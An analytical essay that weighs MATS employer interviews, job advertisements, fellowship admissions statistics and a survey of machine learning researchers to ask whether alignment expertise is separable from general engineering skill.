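People who hire for alignment work learn something about which abilities are hard to find, and the fellowship MATS has interviewed them twice. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 interviews of half an hour to two hours with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts, all of whom spoke anonymously. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS held 23 more, mostly with team leads, founders and hiring managers.

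Neither study reports how many people gave each answer. MATS calls the later one a synthesis of interview impressions, and chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field. It also has a stake in the results, since it trains people for these jobs and raises money to keep doing so. The two studies are best read as a well-connected observer's impressions from a few dozen conversations with people who were willing to talk.

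### What teams wanted in 2024

The 2024 study ranked the demand for Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers by type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founder already supplies the agenda |
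| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Growing teams need managers |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer work on established directions |

University researchers also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. Few organisations wanted another Connector, but most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

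Connectors may still be hard to replace. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most of the small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea, so they already had the person they would otherwise have needed most. An organisation that had lost its founder would presumably have answered differently.

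Many people wanted to be Connectors and applied to MATS and similar programmes, and one interviewee complained that a lot of "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas. This fits the loss view, which predicts that many people will apply and few will be good enough. But there were also few Connector posts, so the interviews can't show how hard it would have been to fill more of them.

For Iterators, the 2024 study mostly supports the survival view. Nearly all of them had first proved themselves in another field, often as productive engineers in industry or academia, and even inexperienced ones could contribute to a team with many experiments to run. Outsiders may need six months or more to learn the field, but yams and colleagues wrote that acquiring the skills for a meaningful contribution usually takes years, which is why MATS prefers applicants who are "90 percent of the way there". These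 estimates are compatible if most of the years go into general technical skill and only the last months into alignment. They also thought that Iterators with enough experience often do well in posts designed for Connectors, so some people seem to learn problem framing on the job.

### The shortage of supervisors

By late 2025 technical teams still preferred Iterators, but MATS found that a lack of senior people limited how many Iterators they could take on. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers. Organisations with money to spend therefore turned away promising juniors and looked for people who could set an agenda and work with little supervision. Some larger organisations were exceptions, because they had room for more staff but couldn't get approval for the posts.

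Research taste, which for MATS includes working without constant guidance, was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Some employers also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

The shortage fits the loss view, but it would also occur in any field that grows fast enough. If a field doubles every two years and people need four years to learn to supervise, at most a quarter of its members can have been in it long enough, unless senior people join from elsewhere. So it matters whether a senior machine learning researcher from another field could supervise alignment work. MATS doesn't report how often organisations tried this or how it went.

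Some of the shortage may be of ordinary managers. When the 2024 study came out, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that managers were the team's most important hire. The team wanted people who had managed others, had research or engineering experience, and were enthusiastic about its research and mission, but it did not list previous alignment research as a requirement. A member of the MATS team replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so even a few competent managers from outside the field could increase its capacity considerably.

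The way organisations hire also makes it hard to tell whether outsiders lack ability or just references. Employers told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with the person, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgment they trusted, and that this counted for more than publications, interviews or credentials. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors call all their students brilliant. A very good physicist or machine learning researcher who has never worked with anyone in alignment therefore starts at a disadvantage.

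Dispersal would make the problem worse for newcomers, because fewer active alignment researchers could vouch for them. It would matter less for former alignment researchers, whose old colleagues could still recommend them.

### What employers expect automation to change

Most of the technical organisations in the 2025 study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. Organisations expected that over two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more research taste, strategic judgment, people skills, and ability to direct AI systems.

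Their reasoning came partly from software. Senior engineers were getting much more out of AI coding tools than junior engineers, because they noticed when the generated code was poorly designed. Junior engineers often accepted the code uncritically, and someone had to rewrite it later. But recognizing poor software design is a general engineering skill, and a capabilities engineer has as much chance to develop it as an alignment researcher. Automation could therefore make judgment more valuable without making alignment expertise any more separate. The loss view would apply to a growing share of the work only if the scarce judgment is about which safety questions to study.

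These forecasts are largely untested. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs didn't consistently agree, and MATS has not formally checked how well that year's report held up. Teichman's impression was that the three types were still sound, but that companies were starting to look for a mixture of Iterator and Connector, or at least for Iterators with extremely good research taste.

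### Two tracks inside the frontier companies

The 2025 MATS finding most relevant to separability is that frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, treat safety research and safety implementation as different jobs. Researchers explore and test new ideas, and implementers put those ideas into production systems without making the model worse at other things. Nobody can study implementation outside the companies, and it takes senior software skills that people usually acquire over years in industry.

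Companies fill implementation posts largely from their existing engineering staff, who already know the systems and standards, so fellowship graduates have a hard time getting those posts. But companies will consider them for research posts if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models, or are strongly committed to the mission.

Rohin Shah gives a similar account of Google DeepMind, where the main difficulty is now getting safety work into the product. He told Wiblin that his team needed more software engineering, relative to machine learning research, than it had needed a year or two before. Shah is a named source who runs such a team, but MATS doesn't name its interviewees, so he could have been one of them.

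The survival view therefore looks right for implementation. A company that broke up its safety team would still employ the engineers it normally draws on to fill these posts, and former safety researchers would learn more about its production systems in their new jobs. Much of what an implementer needs is what Becker calls specific training, so an excellent machine learning researcher from another company would lack it too.

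The research track gives the loss view some support. Frontier companies already employ many capable machine learning engineers, and if general skill were enough, they would have less reason to consider outsiders with specific expertise or commitment. But MATS says only that companies can consider such people, not that internal candidates did badly. Evaluating language models is also a technical speciality that many engineers could learn. Commitment to the mission is a motivation, so part of this evidence is about what people want to work on.

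The two tracks also depend on each other. Shah's team could concentrate on implementation because it already had plenty of ideas. If a company closed its research track and kept its implementers, they might work through the existing ideas for a long time before anyone noticed a loss. The company would have trouble when they ran out, or when a model failed in a way none of those ideas covered.

### Ten job advertisements

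Job advertisements are a more direct record of what employers ask for. Ten that were open at some point in 2026 cover several kinds of alignment work. One is Anthropic's, for its Alignment Science team. Google DeepMind advertised a research post, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), and an implementation post, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026).

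OpenAI advertised five roles: *Researcher, Alignment*; *Researcher, Alignment Science*; *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, about whether a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour; *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*; and *Researcher, Misalignment Research*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advertised *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* for its Alignment Red Team, which searches models for misalignment, and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* for its Model Transparency team.

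| Employer and team | Required or main qualifications | Preferred or optional | Prior safety experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | Significant engineering experience; some empirical AI research; some familiarity with safety research | Research papers; work with language models and reinforcement learning | Familiarity only |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | Three years in software or machine learning; work with research teams | Applied safety research; training large models | Preferred |
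| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Mitigations | Five years of software development; three years testing, maintaining or launching products | Higher degree; language model development or safety evaluation | One of several preferred backgrounds |
| OpenAI, Alignment | PhD or equivalent research experience; strong engineering; deep understanding of alignment techniques | None listed separately | Knowledge, but no set experience |
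| OpenAI, Alignment Science | Hands-on work with large models; reinforcement learning, evaluation or adjacent research | None listed separately | No |
| OpenAI, CoT Monitorability | Hands-on work with large models; depth in alignment, empirical machine learning or a related area | Work on interpreting written reasoning | No |
| OpenAI, Agent Safety | Strong execution in engineering or applied research; motivation | None listed separately | Expressly not needed |
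| OpenAI, Misalignment Research | Four years in red-teaming, security, adversarial machine learning or a related safety field; strong research record | Higher degree or equivalent experience | Yes, but security counts |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Red Team | A substantial project in AI safety, security or alignment; a year of professional Python | Knowledge of alignment literature and threat models; papers at leading conferences | Yes, but security counts |
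| AI Security Institute, Model Transparency | Scientists: language model research and good research taste. Engineers: software for research teams | Scientists: alignment evaluations; training at MATS or similar | Optional |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe who might suit the job, so most of their entries are softer than formal requirements.

None of the ten employers' teams requires previous alignment research. The two that come closest would both accept a background in security, and both are hiring for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. This fits Richard Ngo's comparison of alignment research with cybersecurity. Practice in looking for rare failures may be the hardest experience to do without, and people can get it outside alignment but don't necessarily get it by training models. Two advertisements are too few to establish this, but they suggest that security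 is a third source of suitable people, alongside machine learning and alignment.

Employers seldom require knowledge of threat models. The AI Security Institute lists it only as highly desirable, even for the team that looks for misalignment. For its other team, the institute requires scientists, but not engineers, to have good research taste and be able to find flaws in safety claims. This is close to the division between research leads and contributors. In two advertisements, OpenAI asks for someone who can turn an ambiguous question about a model's behaviour into a concrete experiment. That is a form of problem framing, but on the scale of a single study, and a strong experimentalist from elsewhere in machine learning might already be able to do it.

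The salaries don't clearly support the loss view's prediction that employers pay more for safety experience. OpenAI offers $380,000–500,000 on the agent safety team, where applicants need no safety background, and $295,000–445,000 for the misalignment post, where it asks for four years of relevant experience. But salaries start lower still, at $250,000, for the two posts where applicants are mainly asked for experience with large models. Urgency and seniority could easily explain these differences.

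Advertisements also tend to describe the least qualified person an employer would consider, not the one it hires. Google DeepMind formally requires at least three years of general technical experience for the research post. But Farquhar and Shah tell applicants whose previous jobs don't show a concern with extreme risks that it is "really important" to explain why they want to change direction. Only a fairly small number of applicants get past the screening interview. A team could truthfully advertise that safety experience is optional and still hire mostly people who have it.

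The posts are also mainly for people joining an existing research programme. The 2025 interviews suggest that employers fill the most senior posts largely through people they have worked with. If so, advertisements overrepresent the jobs for which the survival view is most plausible. Employers can also be wrong about what they need, and neither the interviews nor the advertisements show how the people hired later performed.

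### Hiring into a team that already exists

An employer that doesn't ask for safety experience can count on colleagues to supply what a new hire lacks. The low entry requirements are therefore evidence that a functioning team can absorb engineers without safety experience, but much weaker evidence that those engineers could rebuild the team if everyone else left.

The same limitation applies to advice a MATS team member gave when discussing the study by yams and colleagues. To set up new safety teams at an existing organisation, this person would look for one or two Amplifiers and five to ten Iterators per team, and didn't mention Connectors. That makes sense if somebody at the organisation already has a research agenda for the teams to follow.

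The speed of a dispersed field's recovery would then depend on how many supervisors it had left. If each could train five newcomers at a time, for example, twenty supervisors could take on 100 people at once, but two could take on only ten, however many good engineers applied. Some newcomers would eventually become supervisors, so the company could start with only two if it had several years, but no employer in either study described starting with none.

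## What predicts performance in an alignment fellowship

Besides interviewing employers, MATS tests thousands of applicants, admits a few, and asks mentors to rate those it admits, so it has records of how its own choices turned out. MATS (2026) is a set of 31 statistical analyses of these records, dated May 2026, with no named author. Whoever wrote them had access to internal application data and was advising on the next round of admissions, but MATS does not appear to have confirmed the results publicly. Some details match outside accounts. For example, an applicant's post, *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), also describes a test of research taste set in a fictional scenario.

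MATS numbers its cohorts and runs about two a year. The tenth, in summer 2026, drew about 2,200 applicants. A language model screened them and graded their materials, and roughly 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, which led to about 120 offers. For experimental research, the grade was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, or 17.5% of the whole score. The tenth cohort had just started when the analyses appeared, so mentors had not yet rated its fellows, and all the evidence about performance comes from earlier cohorts.

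### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. If two admitted applicants scored 90 and 60, and three rejected ones scored 70, 50 and 40, the admitted applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

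A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same people. It is +1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when they are exactly opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of people and *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks. Suppose that the best, second, third and fourth coders among four fellows come second, first, fourth and third in their mentors' ratings. Each of them has moved by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

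Applicants to the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same coding test, made by the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives these results:

| Cohort | Applicants tested | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with scores and ratings | Rank correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
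| Eighth | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants with high coding scores were considerably more likely to get in, but mentors rated them no higher than other fellows once they were in. At face value, this counts against the survival view, which predicts that tests of engineering skill identify who will do well. Coding scores also didn't predict higher ratings for research execution alone (the correlations were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04), so the result isn't explained by mentors also rating safety knowledge and motivation.

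The samples are small, so each correlation could easily be off by 0.25 in either direction. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to +0.06. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the fellows show no strong positive correlation.

Other parts of the application predicted ratings somewhat better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, a model combined the coding score with the applicant's education and number of skills at each of three levels. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, it also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and safety motivation. The model explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings in the three cohorts. MATS summarizes this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher.

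Even so, the lower summary may be more accurate, because MATS fitted and tested the model on the same fellows. With about 60 fellows, nine random features would explain roughly 15% of the variance. The 8% for the seventh cohort is about what five random features would explain.

Most of the predictive power seems to have come from people reading the applications. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that the four reviewers' scores alone explained 16% of the variance in the eighth cohort and 18% in the ninth, while automated counts of skills explained about 5% and 6%. The comparison doesn't separate the four scores, so the reviewers may have been responding to commitment to safety, or just to independence and a good publication record.

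### One ability or four

Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. If safety knowledge were separate from technical skill, some fellows should score high on research execution and low on safety knowledge, and others the reverse.

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tested for this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that varies most from fellow to fellow. In four cohorts this sum, or factor, explained 60% to 69% of the variance and weighted the four ratings nearly equally. It would have explained about 25% if the ratings were unrelated. A share of 60% to 69% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between any two ratings.

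The abilities might be inseparable. People who run experiments well may also learn the threat models faster, and people who care about the risk may work harder at both. This would suit the survival view, since a company could then hire for general ability and get the other abilities too.

MATS attributes the pattern to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of someone influences every specific rating. A mentor whose fellow has just produced a good paper may assume, without checking, that the fellow also understands alignment. The same mentor gives all four scores, so the ratings could look the same whether the cause is a halo effect or inseparable abilities. A written test of safety knowledge would help tell these explanations apart, as would using a different rater for each ability.

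Reviewers' grades of the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme provide a partial check. If fellows differed mainly in one general ability, these grades should have agreed with the mentors' ratings, but MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. These low correlations slightly favour the halo effect, though the grades may be poor measurements, since they hardly correlated with later publications either.

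Mentors also seem to have distinguished somewhat between the ratings. After the general factor, the next largest explained 21% to 23% of the variance in every cohort. If the ratings reflected only one general ability and random error, each of the three remaining factors would explain 10% to 13%. The second factor might separate technical skill from commitment, but MATS doesn't report what it consists of and warns against reading much into it with only about 100 fellows per cohort.

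### How selection hides a correlation

MATS could compare coding scores with ratings only among people it had admitted, and it had admitted them partly for their coding scores. Studying only people selected on a trait weakens the observed correlation between that trait and performance. This effect, called range restriction, can be severe.

Suppose that performance is the sum of two independent traits, *P* = *A* + *B*, where *A* is coding skill, *B* is everything else, and each has a variance of 1. Among all applicants, the correlation between *A* and *P* is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If a fellowship admits only the 10% of applicants with the highest *P*, then *P* varies much less among those admitted. For a normal distribution, its variance falls to a fraction *v* ≈ 0.17 of the variance among all applicants.

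Selection leaves the difference *A* − *B* untouched, because that difference is unrelated to the sum. Since *A* is half of the sum plus half of the difference, its variance among those admitted is (1 + *v*)/2, and its correlation with performance is

*r* = √(*v* / (1 + *v*)) ≈ 0.38

So the correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.38, although coding matters as much as before. Noise in the mentors' ratings would reduce it further. For instance, if ratings correlated at 0.7 with true performance among the fellows, coding scores would correlate with ratings at about 0.27.

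This is still higher than MATS found, but the example assumes that the two traits have the same relative weights in admission as in performance. Two rows of the following table are calculated without that assumption.

| Weight of coding in admission, relative to everything else | Weight of coding in performance, relative to everything else | Correlation of coding with performance, all applicants | Same correlation, those admitted |
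|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The rows with a weight of 0.48 are closer to MATS, because they give the coding test an AUC of about 0.73 for admission, while equal weights would give about 0.87. In the last row, coding skill matters a good deal among applicants but has no correlation with performance among fellows. MATS would only have to weigh the test about a quarter too heavily for this to happen.

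Selection also creates a trade-off between traits. If coding and everything else are uncorrelated among applicants and count equally towards admission, their correlation among those admitted is about −0.71, because people who are weak in one had to be strong in the other to get in. This could explain why coding scores correlated negatively with mission alignment in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), since strong commitment may have made up for a modest coding score. It also makes the agreement among the mentors' four ratings more surprising. Selection should have weakened the correlations between those abilities, so either they are closely linked in the applicant pool or the halo effect is strong.

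A comparison with another engineering test suggests that a low correlation in such a group can mean very little. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a group of MATS projects in the tenth cohort and gave 87 of the remaining applicants a five-hour research engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that coding test scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with scores on this test (interval −0.08 to +0.36), though one would expect a coding test to predict them fairly well. The correlation for the overall application score was 0.05. MATS attributes the low correlations to the small sample and severe range restriction.

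The coding result is therefore a good reason for MATS to give the test less weight. But it isn't evidence that engineering skill is unimportant in alignment research, since nearly all the fellows had enough of it to get in. To find out how much engineering skill matters, MATS would have to admit some applicants regardless of their scores and see how they did. The result also doesn't show that alignment ability is separate from engineering ability, because the same pattern would appear if mentors' ratings were mostly noise.

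The analyses recommended dropping the test or relying on it less, but MATS has changed it instead. Applicants for autumn 2026 took a test about writing evaluations of language models' outputs, according to the applicant's post mentioned earlier. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS set a coding assessment lasting three to five hours. The autumn applicant had a background in mathematics and automated planning, no machine learning experience on the CV, and a coding score that seemed to be among the lowest. The applicant still got a place with OpenAI's safety team, and thinks an essay was the main reason for the interview.

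### Signs of safety knowledge and commitment

MATS asked applicants for its tenth cohort to rank AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking. This is the nearest thing in the data to a test of threat-model knowledge. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the score predicted whether at least one mentor listed an applicant as someone they wanted, with an AUC of 0.65. Mentors listed 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth of scores, 8.4% in the middle fifth and 15.1% in the highest.

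The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had done, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted performance (AUC 0.53). Years of involvement did slightly better (0.60), though only about half of the applicants gave usable answers. MATS suggests that the count doesn't distinguish somebody with one substantial project from somebody with three superficial ones. If that's right, attending safety courses doesn't guarantee threat-model knowledge, and an employer who hires people for having taken several may not get much of it.

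An applicant can get a high risk-ranking score by knowing the arguments or by knowing what people in the field tend to believe, and an expert with an unusual view would do badly. Most of the score's effect came from low scorers dropping out before the last stage, where the AUC was 0.61. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the risk score to the overall application score improved predictions of who got listed only from 0.68 to 0.71, which could be chance.

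Research taste predicted whom mentors wanted about as well as technical skill did. In the test of research taste, 393 applicants who had reached the last stage assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives an AUC of 0.63 for the test, against 0.62 for the overall application score among the same people. Mentors listed 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them.

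The taste score had almost no correlation (0.03) with the overall application score. This is weak evidence that taste is separate from technical skill, because range restriction applies here too: these people had already passed a cut based largely on the application score. The test also seems to need little knowledge of alignment. The autumn applicant remembered it as mainly thinking up hypotheses and deciding which follow-ups to pursue, which a good physicist might do well. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as high on average as the best group, so a high score doesn't always reflect the applicant's own judgment.

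Mentors in different areas also wanted different skills. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimated how strongly each skill affected an applicant's chances with three kinds of mentors. Interpretability mentors, who study what goes on inside models, gave most weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors working on AI control and oversight gave most weight to software engineering and soft skills. Machine learning engineering helped modestly with both groups and with the third, mentors who test models for dangerous capabilities. A company that kept its machine learning engineers would keep a skill that all three groups want, but it might lose the mathematicians whom interpretability teams want most.

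These results all concern whom mentors chose. The only comparable evidence on how previous contact with the field relates to fellows' performance comes from data on referees in the ninth cohort. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compared 86 fellows' average ratings out of 10. The 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, and those without one averaged 7.31. The 40 with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, and those without one averaged 7.67.

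The loss view would predict this pattern. The 7.90 for fellows with academic referees from other technical sciences might also support Wentworth, who wants to recruit physicists, but there were only nine such fellows. The differences are small, and knowing that a fellow had a safety referee didn't improve predictions that already used the reviewers' scores.

### Whether fellows need to understand the risk

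The mentors' ratings are useful evidence only if mentors value what matters for alignment. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, and Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, argued about this on the forum LessWrong after Kidd published *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd had said that the standard for admission to MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka answered that the typical fellow's quality had obviously been falling, and that by the end of a programme half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk.

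Kidd thought that figure was wrong, and cited a fall in the acceptance rate from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, along with rising mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements. The fall in the acceptance rate mainly reflects a rise in applications. The mentor ratings don't clearly support Kidd for the period the later analyses cover. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings of 7.20 in the sixth cohort, 7.34 in the seventh, 7.16 in the eighth, which was the latest when Kidd wrote, and 7.52 in the ninth. Kidd may have been thinking mostly of earlier cohorts, which the analysis leaves out.

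Habryka guessed that ratings were rising because more mentors wanted only machine learning skill. Kidd largely agreed about the mentors and saw it as an advantage. He said more of them now care mainly about how well fellows execute research, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. Even most of the technical mentors Habryka respects seem to think fellows can learn strategy and taste on the job. Kidd had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows took much interest. Like the employers in the 2025 interviews, he thought automation might make strategic knowledge more valuable.

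If Kidd is right about what mentors want, their ratings mostly measure execution and are poor evidence of how well fellows frame problems. A fellow who ran excellent experiments on an unimportant question could get a high rating, and the average rating might stay the same even if fellows in general became worse at strategic understanding.

Habryka conceded that people can often learn strategy and taste on the job. He disagreed about motivation, and felt "very doomy" about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk. He also doubted that mentors' strategic judgment was reliable, because many good researchers don't know what matters most for the field. In his view, hiring by large organisations pressures fellowships to train people who can carry out someone else's plan, when the field also needs people who can lead.

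Another participant in the discussion, who helped MIRI recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020, said the clearest effect was on someone who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, that person took a job in capabilities research at OpenAI. One case can't show how common this is, and MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency and security. But the case fits Habryka's concern, since a fellow can acquire every skill that MATS measures and then use those skills for something else.

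Richard Ngo, who has mentored MATS fellows, thought that wanting to understand deeply how intelligence works mattered more than concern about existential risk, both for interpretability hires and for technical researchers in general. He saw such concern as only sometimes a sign of that desire. The only condition in *Richard Ngo*, the description of his MATS projects, is that fellows try to reach a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. Most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session had struck him as fairly shallow.

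Ngo attributed some of the shallowness to incentives, because a fellow's career benefits most from a finished project that others can easily judge, even when the mentor would prefer careful thought. He spent an internship in 2017 mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced some blog posts and nothing that would have impressed an employer, but he believes it led him to think more deeply about the subject later. He therefore picked people for his latest cohort who seemed happy to do the same, and he didn't yet know how it would turn out.

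Habryka replied that he had been thinking mainly of people he would hire at Lightcone, where he wants staff who support its mission. He felt less strongly about the field as a whole, and could imagine being excited about a fellowship devoted to understanding intelligence. This narrows the disagreement. Kidd and Habryka both think people can often learn taste at work, which supports the survival view as long as there are teams to learn it in. Habryka still worries about what people choose to do with their skills, and Ngo still worries about whether they are curious enough to study hard questions.

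Nobody has measured how many fellows understand the case for existential risk. A fellow who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts commented on *AI safety undervalues founders* that most people in the eighth were very concerned about existential risk, but some had apparently never thought about it. The fellow guessed that quality had fallen slightly overall, recalling that the fourth cohort had more people who were plainly incompetent but also more who were memorably impressive. If a few exceptional people produce most of the important work, a selection process could raise a cohort's average rating and still turn those people away.

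## What machine learning researchers know about alignment

Everyone in the MATS data had applied to an alignment fellowship, so even the risk-ranking score compared only people who were already interested in alignment. A company that had lost its alignment team would also have to draw on engineers who had never shown interest in it. How quickly they could take over depends partly on what they already know and on whether learning more would make them want to do the work.

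### A survey of eight terms

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Around 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms.

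| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it, all respondents | Same, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise and evaluate AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals | 63% | 70% |
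| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which programs learn from data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A simple method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
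| Markov random fields | Graphs showing which variables depend directly on one another | 41% | 44% |

According to the body of Field's paper, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, 23% knew scalable oversight that well, 21% instrumental convergence, and 8% coherent extrapolated volition. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't fit the figures in the body. Another 16% must have known the term a little, and the remaining 63% include an unreported number who had only heard of it.

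Safety researchers knew the safety terms better than the other groups did, and the machine learning terms slightly less well. But the comparison probably depends on only seven or eight safety researchers. The percentages for the professions fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers, and that group's average answer to every opinion question is a whole number of sevenths, as it would be if seven people answered. With one or two different people in the group, the small difference in machine learning knowledge could have disappeared.

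The difference in safety knowledge is harder to dismiss, since most of the academics hardly knew three of the four safety terms. People can evidently publish machine learning research without learning the vocabulary of alignment, so the two bodies of knowledge are separable in practice. If people interested in safety were more likely to reply, the profession as a whole knew even less than the respondents.

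The safety concepts may still be easy to learn. Each can be stated in a phrase, and a capable engineer could probably read the main arguments behind them in a few days. Learning to apply them to a new model might take much longer, but Field didn't test that.

The survey also doesn't show that empirical alignment work needs these concepts. By subtraction, roughly three-quarters of the non-academics hardly knew empirical risk minimization, although many of them presumably do it whenever they train a model. People may also know the safety ideas under other names. 51% of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to instrumental convergence, but only 37% knew that term even a little. Højmark and colleagues needed a threat model for their study of reward-seeking, but not a theory of what a wiser humanity would want.

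### Missing knowledge or different judgment

Field suspects that some experts dismiss the risks because they haven't encountered the arguments. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the 15% represents only about four people.

Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The calculation seems to include the safety researchers, who knew the terms best and worried most, and those few people could account for much of the correlation. Respondents may also have learned the terms because they were already worried.

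Field also used the survey to test whether information changes minds. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a passage from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and Field couldn't distinguish the changes from chance. But this is weak evidence either way, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past them.

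*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after an hour-long talk and discussion at Harvard. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superhuman AI threatens human extinction, and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin put objections to him. Nine of the 15 people who previously knew a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

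The audience had chosen to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin and Soares didn't ask how many worked in machine learning. Still, familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event. This is a reason not to assume that sceptics just haven't heard the case.

#### Eight weeks of argument

Much longer contact between informed people had less effect. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 concerned that it would. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, because people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, and two were subject experts.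 The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for the project and recommended some of the participants.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The organisers gave the sceptics essays on AI risk, and most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Members of the two groups debated online, and every two weeks each had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their forecasts.

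| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
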